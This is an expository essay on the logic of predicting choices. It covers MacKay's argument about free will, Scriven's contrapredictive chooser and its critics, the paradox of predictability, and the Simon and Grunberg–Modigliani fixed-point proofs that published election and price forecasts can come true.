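Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, therefore lists as a misunderstanding the claim that MacKay simply equated freedom with unpredictability. A storm may be impossible to predict, but that doesn't make it free, and MacKay's diner is free even though an onlooker can predict her order perfectly. The onlooker's prediction that she will order soup is private. It is in his brain and not in hers, so it doesn't affect her order.

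MacKay thought that before lunch she would be right to believe that she had a decision to make, that nobody would make it if she did not, and that she would be responsible for it. He said this depended on a gap in what she could validly believe and required no gap in the chain of causes in her brain.

When MacKay gave his talk on man as a mechanism, Major C. W. Hume asked him about a scientist who calculates that a man will choose prunes out of cussedness if told he will choose porridge. The scientist tells the man he will choose porridge and privately predicts prunes. Hume asked whether this refuted MacKay's argument. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction would no longer be valid if the scientist told the man about it.

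Hume also asked whether a computer program could be in the same position. MacKay agreed that a program could reproduce the logic, but said that a computer only handles symbols of beliefs and does not believe anything, so the question of what is true for the computer does not arise. This reply weakens his case, because if the same logic can hold of a machine that is not free, the logic is not enough to make a person free. A person's freedom must also depend on something about being a believer that the argument does not specify.

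### Is the forecast true?

MacKay had called the onlooker's forecast "valid" for the onlooker but denied that it was "the truth", because he thought nothing could be the truth if the person it described would be wrong to accept it. The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected in 1960 that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. He compared the forecast to statements like "she is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday". The woman cannot believe this without contradicting herself, but it may still be true.

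According to Coghill, MacKay accepted the comparison but saw a difference. Someone who hears that she is mistaken about the day can change her mind and agree that she *was* mistaken. The diner cannot accept the forecast "soup" in this way before she orders. MacKay proposed to call the forecast valid for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for the chooser until after the event, and to keep the word "true" for statements that are true for everybody.

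That wording is unhelpful. If the diner orders soup, then anyone who predicted soup was right. The forecast is unusual because she could not have correctly believed it, but that doesn't affect whether it was true.

The same thing can happen when no choice is involved. Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, considers a prediction that a person will not believe that very prediction. He concludes that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But he treats not believing a statement as equivalent to believing its opposite, and someone who hears the prediction may have no opinion about it. In that case the prediction is true, and every onlooker can correctly say so, but the person would make it false by believing it.

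In 1971 J. W. N. Watkins, who shared Popper's indeterminism, proposed an amendment meant to give a prediction that would be true for everyone. In his version, the onlooker predicts that the diner will order soup *provided that nothing interferes*, and telling her the forecast would count as interference. Everyone can believe this, including the diner. If somebody tells her and she orders salad, the prediction has not been refuted, because its condition was not met. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink finds Watkins's reading convincing.

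MacKay replied in the same year, in "Choice in a mechanistic universe". He rejected the amendment but conceded that a chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a correct prediction of the choice. If the chooser thought he had the power to falsify their secret expectations, MacKay wrote, "he would be deluding himself". MacKay had seemed to say the opposite in the forerunner of the *Mind* article, where he insisted that the chooser has the power to falsify the silent observer's prediction and that the observer is only denying him the opportunity.

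The two statements are compatible if having the power means only that the chooser would falsify the prediction if someone told him about it. But nobody does tell him, and in a deterministic world that fact was determined too. The philosopher C. Stephen Evans made a similar point in 1979. He argued that, on one reading, MacKay shows only that people would act differently if their beliefs were different, and that both the beliefs and the behaviour are still determined. Many philosophers think this is all that freedom requires. They are compatibilists, meaning they think free will can exist in a deterministic world. MacKay was a compatibilist too, but he thought his argument also proved that the future is open for the chooser until he makes the choice.

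### Landsberg and Evans: how weak is this freedom?

Landsberg and Evans (1970), in *Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?*, examined the argument with a thought experiment. A scientist tries to predict the future state of a subject's brain and has to tell the subject the prediction before the time it refers to. Landsberg and Evans considered the possible outcomes under several definitions of free will and concluded that *all* agents in a mechanistic universe have free will only under an "unreasonably weak" definition.

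The diners show why it is hard to avoid this conclusion. For the one who is set on soup, R(soup) = soup. If she would also order soup when nobody spoke, then N = soup, and the forecast has an unconditional claim to her assent. MacKay's usual answer, that a forecast is false if the chooser rejects it, does not apply to her, because rejecting it makes no difference to what she does. Coghill gives an example from his own hotel breakfasts. If a scientist predicted that he would have the full English without beans, he would believe it and it would be true, since there is no way he would have the beans.

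A test based on forecasts of what a person will do therefore puts firm choices in the same class as sneezes. This is a serious problem for a theory of responsibility, because some of the choices we give people most credit for are firm ones. A mother who hears the forecast "you will not poison your child's dinner" would be right to believe it and wrong to reject it, but we would still hold her responsible for feeding the child properly.

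MacKay can avoid this because his definition of freedom mentions a *complete* specification. The proof about D shows that no complete description of the mother's brain has an unconditional claim to her assent. But the same is true when she is about to sneeze. Any creature whose brain encodes its beliefs passes this test at every moment, so the test cannot separate voluntary acts from involuntary ones. MacKay can either judge freedom by forecasts of the act, which makes some deliberate choices unfree, or judge it by complete descriptions of the brain, which makes freedom as weak as Landsberg and Evans complained.

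The debate continued in the same journal for several years. Landsberg and Evans published an extension of their paper in 1972, and in 1973 MacKay answered Larry De Witt, who had accused him of relying on a hidden assumption. Coghill thinks MacKay easily answered several critics in his 1971 and 1973 replies because they had misread him. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, had treated the argument as one about the speed of computation, and Irving Thalberg had taken it to mean that future brain states have no causes. MacKay had allowed his super-scientist unlimited powers of calculation and had granted that every brain state has a cause, so neither objection applies to his claim.

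William Hasker's 1978 objection is harder to dismiss. Hasker, who held that determinism rules out freedom, imagined a forecast that includes a prediction that the chooser will believe it. In a deterministic world, the scientist may know for certain that this prediction is true. MacKay replied that in the "court of logic" the forecast still has no unconditional claim to be believed, because it would be false if the chooser disbelieved it. Hasker answered that on those terms no such forecast could have an unconditional claim, so MacKay's conclusion was a tautology and nothing of interest followed from it.

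MacKay is right that the forecast "salad" would be false if the diner in the table rejected it. But if determinism is true and the scientist has read her brain correctly, she is going to believe it, and she would reject it only if the past or the laws of nature were different. As Coghill points out, what a person would be correct to believe is different from what that person is *able* to believe. MacKay's definition of freedom requires that the chooser be able to falsify the forecast, but his test only addresses whether she would be correct to believe it.

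### A fallacy and a repair

Coghill adds his own objection, about the word "inevitable". Given the laws of nature, it is necessary that *if* the diner's brain is in state 1, she orders soup. It would be a modal fallacy to conclude that if her brain is in state 1, her ordering soup is necessary in itself, since her brain might have been in another state. MacKay wanted to say that her order is inevitable for the onlooker but not for her. Coghill replies that it is not inevitable for anyone in this strict sense, and that she can accept the necessary if-then statement as readily as the onlooker can.

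Coghill then tries to rebuild the argument by comparing two situations. In one, nobody tells the diner anything, her brain is in state 1, and she orders soup. In the other, somebody tells her what the scientist has found, so her brain is not in state 1 and the forecast no longer follows. Coghill concludes that in this second situation both soup and salad are possible, and that her future is open.

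The last step fails if determinism still holds, and Coghill says it does. Once she has been told the forecast, her brain is in state 2, and the laws that lead from state 1 to soup also lead from state 2 to some definite order. The diner in the table, who believes what she hears, orders salad. Only the scientist's original calculation is out of date, and a scientist who has studied state 2 can replace it.

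### What the chooser lacks

On Fink's more modest reading of MacKay, people do not know what they will choose while they are still deliberating, because they would have nothing to deliberate about unless at least two options seemed open to them. Fink considers this a kind of ignorance that is compatible with determinism. He argues that a forecast could account for its own effect on the chooser, and that it would then simply be true.

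This doesn't refute MacKay, who had already accepted that such forecasts were possible and explained why the chooser need not believe them. He also had a reason to deny that the chooser is merely ignorant. Ordinarily, we can remedy someone's ignorance by telling them what they don't know. The diner in the table doesn't know that she will order soup, but if we tell her and she believes it, it will no longer be true.

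The argument therefore does show that determinism gives the diner no way to replace her decision with a piece of information. Suppose she reasons that her order is already settled, so she may as well find out what it is instead of deciding. She cannot use the forecast "soup" for this, because it is true only while she doesn't believe it. The forecast "salad" comes true only if she accepts it, so she cannot treat it as a report of something settled independently of her. A diner who is set on soup could use the forecast in this way, but only because she has in effect already decided.

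None of this makes her free in a sense that a determinist would have denied. A determinist can accept every entry in the table and agree that the onlooker can consistently hold a belief that the diner cannot. The argument shows who can correctly believe what, and when. To establish freedom, MacKay must also assume that a choice is up to someone whenever no forecast of it has an unconditional claim to their assent, and the example of the mother at the stove is a reason to doubt that assumption.

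His remark about the pros and cons supports responsibility better. The mother is responsible for the dinner because she cares about the child and acts on that. She would still be responsible if a scientist correctly told her every evening what she was about to do.

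## Scriven: a person who can work out the prediction can defeat it

MacKay's onlooker could predict a diner's order perfectly as long as he kept the prediction to himself. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that the diner can sometimes defeat even a secret prediction. If the diner knows everything the onlooker knows, he can work out the prediction himself and then order something else. Scriven was asking what an observer could infer, whereas MacKay had asked what a chooser could correctly believe. Scriven thought his own result was stronger than MacKay's but true in fewer cases.

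Scriven started from failed forecasts, such as Gallup's prediction that Dewey would win, and concluded that a forecast doesn't have to be published to be defeated. Suppose an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The agent has announced no prediction, but the driver now knows that the agent expects another accident. He may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. The driver only needs to know what the agent expects, and he could also work that out by reasoning.

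### The conditions and the proof

Scriven called a chooser *contrapredictive* if proving the predictor wrong matters more to her than any difference between the options. Let vᵢ be the value to her of option i when the predictor expects it, and let u be the extra value of doing something he does not expect. She is contrapredictive if

u > max vᵢ − min vᵢ

For example, suppose soup is worth 5 to a diner, salad is worth 3 and surprising the predictor is worth 4. If the predictor expects soup, she gets 5 from soup and 3 + 4 = 7 from salad. If he expects salad, she gets 3 from salad and 5 + 4 = 9 from soup. Either way, she does better by ordering the dish he didn't expect. If surprising him were worth only 1, she would order soup whatever he expected.

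The theorem has three conditions:

1. The chooser decides rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.

2. She is contrapredictive towards this predictor.

3. She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

"Information" here includes laws, generalisations and predictive skills as well as data.

Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that she will order soup. He is rational and accepts the information, so he predicts soup. She works out his prediction in time and orders something else. The information therefore implied something false, so some of it must have been false. Scriven concluded that true information never implies which option such a person will choose.

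Sealing the prediction in an envelope makes no difference, because she can work it out without reading it. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." If the theorem is right, a predictor who reasons correctly from true information cannot make this prediction, even in secret.

The predictor can still succeed if he knows something about her that she doesn't know he knows. If he knows she is stubborn but she thinks he doesn't, she may work out that he will predict soup and order salad to spite him. He can foresee this and predict salad. Scriven advised anyone with such an advantage to save it for a large gain, because using it reveals it to the other person.

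### Coins, lucky guesses and a third observer

The diner could also avoid prediction by tossing a coin. With n equally likely options, the predictor would be right one time in n. Scriven considered this less interesting, because it makes a person only as unpredictable as a good roulette wheel. The diner also does better by working out the prediction when she can, since she then surprises the predictor every time and gains an extra u/n on average.

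A person who cannot work out the prediction can add options to make her choice harder to predict. Scriven's example was a Soviet planner choosing a city to bomb. American defenders who concentrate their missiles around one city have a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. With two possible targets, their overall chance is 37.5%, and with five it falls to 15%.

One objection was that a predictor could at least forecast how often the person choosing will pick each option. Scriven replied that she can falsify this too. If the predictor forecasts that she will choose from the first half of the menu r% of the time, she can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This rule fails when r is 50, because following it makes the forecast true. In that case she would need to do something else, such as choosing from the first half 60% of the time.

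A predictor might also guess right. Scriven did not count this as prediction, since nobody could have had any confidence in the guess beforehand. If the guesses were right more often than chance allows, their reliability would be new information, which the chooser could also use. Scriven concluded that a mysterious gadget might predict her choices perfectly throughout a trial period and then have to fail, because the trial had turned its readings into information she could use.

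The hardest case for Scriven is a third person who watches both of them and expects her to do the opposite of whatever the predictor says. Scriven answered that she may want to defeat the third person too, and may know what he knows. But he admitted that someone with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors who each predict a different option. If the menu has two dishes, and one observer predicts soup and the other salad, one of them will be right. On a long menu the third person is less of a threat, because predicting "anything but the soup" leaves many dishes she might order.

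Other critics doubted that a person can always do the opposite of what an all-knowing predictor says. Scriven offered to show that he could. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven conceded that this was fairly trivial, since a person need only respond to the words "you will do A" by doing B.

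### Two machines that simulate each other

To show that nobody could predict the chooser, Scriven needed both her and the predictor to have enough time and computing power to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), called this hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it. Each calculation includes the other, so the more the chooser calculates, the more the predictor has to do, and vice versa.

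Machine P tries to predict machine C by simulating it step by step and then printing what C does. C simulates P until P prints something, and then does the opposite of what P printed. Each simulated step takes the simulating machine at least one step. If P finishes after p steps, C needs at least p + 1, and if C finishes after c steps, P needs at least c + 1. Then p would have to be at least p + 2, which is impossible, so with no limit on their running time, both machines would run forever.

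Now suppose that C can take only 100 steps and orders soup if it has not worked out P's prediction by then. P can take 1,000 steps and runs fast enough to print its prediction before C orders. P simulates C until C runs out of steps and orders soup, so P correctly predicts soup. Scriven's third condition fails because C cannot work out the prediction in time.

If we swap the limits, P stops after 100 steps and prints "soup" as a guess. C has time to see this and orders salad. Scriven's three conditions on the chooser now hold, but P has not worked out what its information implies. P failed because it needed more steps, and a larger machine could have predicted C.

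Lewis and Richardson thought the premise was easy to miss because two similar statements are both true: for any given chooser, some predictor can do enough calculation to predict her, and for any given predictor, some chooser can do enough to defeat him. It doesn't follow that a predictor and a chooser can both do enough calculation when matched against each other, or that there is a chooser whom no predictor could predict.

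Scriven could have given the diner unlimited time, so that she could put off her decision until she had finished calculating. But then the predictor could have unlimited time too. Either both would finish, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all, or neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson refused to accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. It would not help the diner anyway, because she would never choose her lunch.

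They did accept that every predictor has some chooser it cannot predict. Scriven's comparison with Gödel supports only this claim. Gödel's unprovable statement differs from one formal system to the next. Similarly, each increase in a predictor's knowledge would allow new predictions and make others impossible.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a theorem that shows how to build the chooser. For any deterministic predictor that always answers within a stated number of steps, the paper constructs an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of that same experiment and makes the first digit of the result the opposite of the first digit forecast. The experiment can use its own description because of Kleene's recursion theorem. Since it contains a complete run of the predictor, it can always set its result after getting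 the forecast. A second predictor with more steps could still simulate the whole experiment and get the answer right.

### A circuit that calculates nothing

Rummens and Cuypers reject the idea that the problem depends only on who calculates faster. In their version, the predictor reveals its prediction at a fixed time before the act, so the chooser only has to respond to it and doesn't need to simulate anything.

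Takács illustrates this in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent machine has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. It knows every law of nature and exactly how the bulbs are wired, and has all the computing power it needs. It must register its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other color at noon.

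Extra speed doesn't help the predictor here. Neither does reversing its prediction, because the circuit responds to whichever button the machine finally presses. But the example requires the prediction to be announced, which Scriven's argument did not. Lewis and Richardson's objection still holds for his secret prediction, which the chooser has to calculate herself. Rummens and Cuypers accept that without a fixed moment for revealing the prediction, the result depends on how fast the predictor and the chooser are. They add that we can imagine a faster chooser for any given predictor, which is the weaker claim that Lewis and Richardson had already granted.

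The circuit is the same device as the box with two lamps, and nobody would say it has free will. Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that such a device could exist in a deterministic world, since Newton's equations clearly allow a tabletop box with a red and a green light. Scriven himself noted that contrapredictive motivation is easy to program into a computer, so the unpredictability he described is not unique to human behaviour.

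### Does it count against determinism?

Later writers call the puzzle the *paradox of predictability*. In a deterministic world, a predictor that knows the laws and the complete state of the world should be able to predict everything, yet it cannot give a simple circuit a correct prediction of which bulb will light.

What the paradox shows about determinism depends on how determinism is defined. Popper directed his argument against "scientific" determinism, a claim about what can be calculated in advance. Scriven said that his theorem refutes determinism if determinism means that somebody could in principle infer every event beforehand. He preferred to treat determinism as a claim about explanation. Something causes the contrapredictive diner's order, and we could find out afterwards what it was. He denied that his argument refutes the thesis that exact laws govern everything.

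Takács thinks that determinism should mean predictability. One of her reasons is that physicists define quantum mechanics by contrast with full predictability. Another is that determinism without predictability seems empty, because if the universe never exactly repeats, we can make up a "law" connecting any event with whatever followed it. That is a good reason to be strict about what counts as a law, but a strict account of laws need not mention predictors.

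Most philosophers define determinism without referring to prediction. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) quotes Peter van Inwagen's definition, that at any instant exactly one future is physically possible. On a fuller version, the facts at one time, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens later, whether or not anyone works it out. The circuit is a clear example of determinism under this definition.

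Rummens and Cuypers argue that Scriven's proof confuses entailment with the act of inferring. Suppose the superintelligent machine finds no prediction that would remain true once announced, and its program makes it press blue in such cases. The complete information about the situation then implies that the machine will press blue and that the red bulb will light. Everybody, including the machine, can know this in advance, but the machine cannot register the prediction by pressing red, because the blue bulb would then light instead.

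This is a counterexample to Scriven's claim that true information cannot imply what a contrapredictive system will do. Scriven wrongly assumes in his proof that the predictor predicts whatever the information implies. Lewis and Richardson had doubted this assumption for a different reason, which is that the predictor may run out of time. Patrick Suppes had commented on Scriven's paper at a meeting in May 1963, before it was printed. Rummens and Cuypers cite his published comments, *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964), to support their view that the outcome remains fully determined throughout.

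They explain the machine's failure by pointing out that the starting state of the world and the laws of nature already settle both which button the machine presses and which bulb lights. A correct prediction also requires the two to match, which determinism doesn't guarantee. An observer outside the universe would not face this problem, because the laws would not already have settled his forecast.

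The distinction also limits a claim in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025). The paper separates determinism from predictability in practice, but says that determinism implies predictability in principle, since someone who knew the exact initial state could work out how a system will evolve. That is true of an outside observer with unlimited powers, but not of every observer inside the world, and certainly not of one who has to register the answer by pressing a button that controls the result.

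### What stops the predictor?

Ismael argues that nobody inside the world could have the information that Laplace's intelligence would need. In Newton's physics, a list of past events guarantees a later event only if the list is complete, because an unlisted body might exert a force that changes the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so to be certain of an event one minute from now, you would need data from everywhere within a light-minute (about 18 million kilometres). Light from the edge of that region reaches you only as the event happens.

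This does limit predicting with certainty, but it has little to do with the two bulbs, because anyone who knows the wiring and sees the button pressed can tell which bulb will light, barring an accident. The other half of Ismael's explanation, that the prediction is one of the causes of the event, fits the case better. The predictor cannot calculate the outcome without first settling what it will predict.

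Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, looks for the obstacle to prediction in the laws of nature. He defends the view, named after David Hume, that laws are only summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view the laws depend partly on future events, including what the device will do, so a predictor who is going to meet the device cannot know them in advance. But the machine that presses blue by default works out which bulb will light and still registers the wrong answer, so its failure need not come from ignorance of the laws.

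Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács reports, traces the paradox to Turing's proof that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Gijsbers argues that even an observer outside the universe would fail if some system inside it could carry out the observer's method. That system could run the method and do the opposite of the result, even if the observer never told it the prediction.

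Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that Turing's problem concerns what happens over unlimited time. A simulation of an immortal person's next thousand years could not show that she will never take up smoking. This difficulty doesn't arise with the bulb, because it lights at a known time.

Both are partly right. The 2026 theorem applies only to predictors that are certain to stop, and it still uses the method of Turing's proof to show that each of them fails. So Gijsbers has identified the right kind of construction, but it does not depend on whether programs stop. The simplest theorem in Wolpert's later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also supports this. It shows that no device, however powerful, can give the opposite of its own answer.

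Takács thinks the deeper problem is self-prediction. Borrowing from MacKay, she imagines Peter reading on a monitor what he is about to decide, which changes his brain and may put the prediction out of date. But she also supposes that the calculation uses *all* the relevant data, so it must already account for the monitor and for Peter reading it, and anything that follows from the data and the laws will happen. The difficulty is that there may be no message the monitor could show that Peter would then make true.

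Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. That describes the machine at the buttons well, since the button it presses causes the other bulb to light. It does not quite describe Scriven's diner, because her predictor only thinks. She can still defeat him if she has time to finish his calculation and he doesn't have time to finish hers.

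## Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani: a published forecast can still come true

Unlike Scriven's diner, voters and farmers usually don't want to prove the predictor wrong. They react to a forecast because it changes what seems worth doing, and the reaction may be small. Two articles from 1954, eleven years before Scriven's, showed that a forecaster can allow for such reactions and publish a figure that comes true. Herbert Simon's "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions" dealt with election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's "The Predictability of Social Events" dealt with market prices.

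Perdomo notes that Simon said he learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The problem mattered well beyond polling, since some philosophers denied that social science could work like physics, partly because social predictions can be self-defeating. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), which attacks Simon's proof, describes this argument as the background to his article.

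Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, accepted that forecasts change what people do. They asked when the response function R has a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still right after everybody has reacted to it.

### Bandwagons and underdogs

A poll has a *bandwagon effect* if it leads some people to vote for the candidate who is ahead, and an *underdog effect* if it leads some to vote for the one who is behind. Suppose that a candidate called Adams will get 52% of the vote in a two-way race if nobody publishes a forecast. A pollster knows this, and also knows that voters have a mild sympathy for underdogs. If the pollster publishes the forecast p, Adams gets

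R(p) = 0.52 − 0.5(p − 0.5)

She loses half a point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% has no effect, because neither candidate is the underdog.

If the pollster publishes 52%, Adams loses one point and gets 51%. The forecast would have been correct if it had not been published. To find a forecast that stays correct after publication, the pollster sets R(p) equal to p, which gives 1.5p = 0.77, so p is about 0.513. If the pollster publishes 51.3%, Adams loses about 0.7 of a point and gets 51.3%.

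Now suppose that the voters like a winner, and that their reaction is equally strong in the other direction:

R(p) = 0.52 + 0.5(p − 0.5)

Publishing 52% now gives Adams 53%. Setting R(p) equal to p gives 0.5p = 0.27, so the correct public forecast is 54%. The adjustment is three times as large as with underdog voters, although voters react just as strongly. This is because raising the forecast strengthens the bandwagon reaction, so the forecast has to go up further, whereas lowering it for underdog voters weakens their reaction, so less adjustment is needed.

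The forecast of 54% is accurate, but publishing it gives Adams two extra points. The only figure the pollster could publish without affecting the result is 50%, which would be false, so a pollster who wants to be right without influencing the election has to publish nothing. The 54% forecast also fails MacKay's standard for a statement that people would be wrong to reject, because Adams would get 52% if the voters all ignored it.

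A stronger bandwagon effect can even change the winner. If the 0.5 in front of the bracket becomes 1.5, a published forecast that Adams will get 46% comes true, because it lowers her share from 52% to 46%. She would have won if nobody had published a forecast, but the pollster still predicted the result correctly.

Simon took such reactions as given, and later writers tried to explain them. Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, argues that it can be rational to follow a poll. Some voters know how capable the candidates are and others don't. A candidate's strong showing in a poll partly reflects what the informed voters know, so the uninformed take it as evidence of his ability. But he may also be doing well because the public has moved towards his opinions, and the uninformed cannot tell how much of his lead comes from that. In that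 case they overestimate his ability, and he wins by more than he would have without the poll.

### A forecast of the wheat price

Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for a typical commodity with a set of equations. As Palacio-Vera explains, the solution to these equations is the correct private prediction of the price. The price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and a published forecast can change that expectation.

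Suppose wheat farmers grow 10 million bushels for every dollar they expect a bushel to fetch. The crop then sells for $12 a bushel, less 5 cents for every million bushels on the market. Last year's price was $10 and the farmers expect the same again, so they grow 100 million bushels and the price falls to $7. An economist who works this out and forecasts $7 will be right if she tells nobody.

If she publishes her forecast and the growers believe it, they plant only 70 million bushels, and the price is $8.50. In general, if she publishes a price of P dollars, the growers plant 10P million bushels, and the price is

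R(P) = 12 − 0.5P

This equals P when P is 8. If she publishes $8, the growers plant 80 million bushels, which sell at $8.

The answer depends on how far the growers believe her. Suppose they expect a price midway between last year's and the one she publishes. If she publishes $8, they expect $9, plant 90 million bushels and get $7.50. The correct public forecast is now $7.60, because if she publishes that, they expect $8.80, plant 88 million bushels and get $7.60. Palacio-Vera points out that each way of forming expectations has its own correct forecast.

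The growers could also do the economist's calculation themselves. John Muth proposed in 1961 that people's expectations tend to match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Growers who did this would expect $8 without being told and would plant 80 million bushels. The private and public forecasts would then be the same, so publication would make no difference. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, some economists hoped that the line of theory that began with Grunberg and Modigliani would completely solve the problem of predictions that change what they predict.

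### The proof for a single number

The examples used straight lines, which are easy to solve, but the theorem covers any reaction R that meets two conditions. R must be *continuous*, which means that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome must also stay within the range the forecaster chooses from, which is 0 to 1 for a share of the vote.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the idea with a drawing of a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, so the correct forecasts lie there. The curve for R starts on the left side of the square, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right side, on or below it. A curve drawn between those points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal.

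The drawing can be turned into a proof. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

1. No share of the vote is below 0, so g(0) is at least 0. No share is above 1, so g(1) is at most 0. If either is exactly 0, that forecast is correct and the proof is finished.

2. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Look at the midpoint, 0.5. If g is 0 there, 0.5 is correct. If g is positive there, keep the upper half of the range, and if it is negative, keep the lower half. In both cases g is positive at the left end of the half we keep and negative at the right end.

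3. Halve that range in the same way, and go on. Unless one of the midpoints turns out to be correct, the ranges close in on a single number, p*.

4. The left ends come as close to p* as we like, and g is positive at all of them. Since g has no jumps, g(p*) cannot be negative. The right ends show in the same way that it cannot be positive. So g(p*) = 0, and R(p*) = p*.

The proof does not depend on how strongly voters react to the forecast or in which direction. They may move toward the leader at some published figures and away from her at others, and they need not be rational or trust the pollster. There may be several correct forecasts, as in the strong bandwagon example, but there is always at least one.

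Without continuity, there may be no published forecast that comes true. Suppose that voters look only at who is ahead and, like the contrarian diner, go against the forecast. Adams gets 48% if the forecast gives her 50% or more, and 52% if it gives her less. The only possible results are then 48% and 52%, but a forecast of 48% produces 52% and a forecast of 52% produces 48%, so no published forecast can be correct.

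Simon assumed that a large electorate doesn't behave like this, an assumption critics later attacked. Each voter makes an all-or-nothing choice, but different voters change sides at different poll figures. In Cukierman's model, voters are spread out from left to right, and each weighs a candidate's apparent ability against how far the candidate's views are from their own. A slightly better poll wins over only the few who were almost persuaded already. Support jumps if many voters change sides at the same figure, which could happen if they all care whether the candidate is above 50%.

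The other condition, that the outcome stays between fixed limits, holds automatically for vote shares but not for prices. Suppose sellers always charge a dollar more than the published forecast. Then R(P) = P + 1, which is continuous but has no fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore had to assume that prices have limits. If there is a highest price any buyer can pay, the sellers eventually reach it, and a forecast of that price comes true.

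### Several numbers at once

Forecasters often publish several numbers together, and the reaction to one can affect the others. Suppose that the growers can plant barley as well as wheat. If the economist publishes a wheat price of w dollars and a barley price of b dollars, the prices turn out to be

wheat: 10.5 − 0.5w + 0.25b

barley: 7 − 0.5b + 0.25w

A higher barley forecast encourages growers to move land from wheat to barley, which makes wheat scarcer and more expensive. A higher wheat forecast has the same effect on barley. If the economist publishes $8 for wheat and $6 for barley, both forecasts come true. But if she keeps wheat at $8 and publishes $4 for barley, wheat sells at $7.50 and barley at $7. Whether the wheat forecast comes true depends on the barley forecast, so she has to work out the two together.

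The halving proof doesn't work when the forecast contains two numbers. With one number, a wrong forecast is either too high or too low, which shows which half to keep. With two, the pair of outcomes can lie in any direction from the pair of forecasts. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, relied on a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved around 1910. It applies to any region that is bounded, includes its edge, and contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a continuous rule sends every point of such a region to a point in the same region, at least one point stays where it is.

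For two prices with upper and lower limits, the region is a rectangle. For an election with three candidates, it is a triangle, because their shares add up to 100% and each corner is a result where one candidate gets every vote. Each point is a complete forecast, and R sends it to the result that would follow if it were published. A point that R leaves in place is a forecast that comes true in full. The same holds for fifty prices, although the region then has too many dimensions to draw.

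The shape of the region matters. Turning a flat ring by a few degrees is a continuous motion that keeps every point within the ring, but it moves all of them, because the centre of the turn lies in the hole. The same turn leaves the centre of a solid disc in place.

The theorem covers only the numbers that the forecaster publishes. Perdomo points out that the standard used in the 1954 articles was overall agreement between prediction and outcome, the weakest of several standards that statisticians now use. A forecast that Adams will get 51.3% of the national vote can come true even if the pollster was badly wrong about how young people and old people would vote, as long as the mistakes cancel out.

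### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions" (quoted in Palacio-Vera). Someone who can correctly predict an outcome privately, and who knows how people will react to the forecast, can in principle also publish a correct forecast.

The election example supports them on one point. Suppose the pollster has the underdog reaction right but has drawn a bad sample, so the private forecast gives Adams 52% when he would really get 50% without a published forecast. The pollster publishes 51.3% as before, and Adams gets 49.3%. The public forecast is wrong by two points, the same error as in the private one. Gallup's last poll in 1948 put Truman about five points too low, and allowing for the effect of publication would not have corrected the errors from quota sampling and ending polling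 early.

But a pollster who is mistaken about the reaction can do worse than one who ignores it. Suppose the private figure of 52% is right, but the pollster adjusts for an underdog effect when the voters are really bandwagon voters. The pollster publishes 51.3% and Adams gets 52.7%, an error of 1.3 points. If the pollster had ignored the reaction and published 52%, the error would have been only one point.

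Pollsters have reason to worry about this. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that published studies disagree about how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. In their account, voters follow the leader as a mental short cut and support the underdog out of concern for fairness. If both effects occur in the same electorate, the pollster needs to know their relative strength, which may differ from one election to the next.

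So the conclusion holds only if private prediction includes knowing what would happen after every forecast the forecaster might publish, which is much more than knowing what will happen if they publish nothing. Palacio-Vera calls this requirement stringent, because the forecaster needs to know every equation in the model and how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast might exist without anyone ever discovering it.

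His own model requires less. The people in it revise their expectations when their forecasts turn out wrong. If enough of them are "hermits", who go against the crowd, a correct public prediction is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. Wheat growers are rather like hermits, since each has a reason to plant less if the others will plant more. If nearly everyone is a "tracker", who follows the crowd, the forecaster's main difficulty is getting people to believe the prediction.

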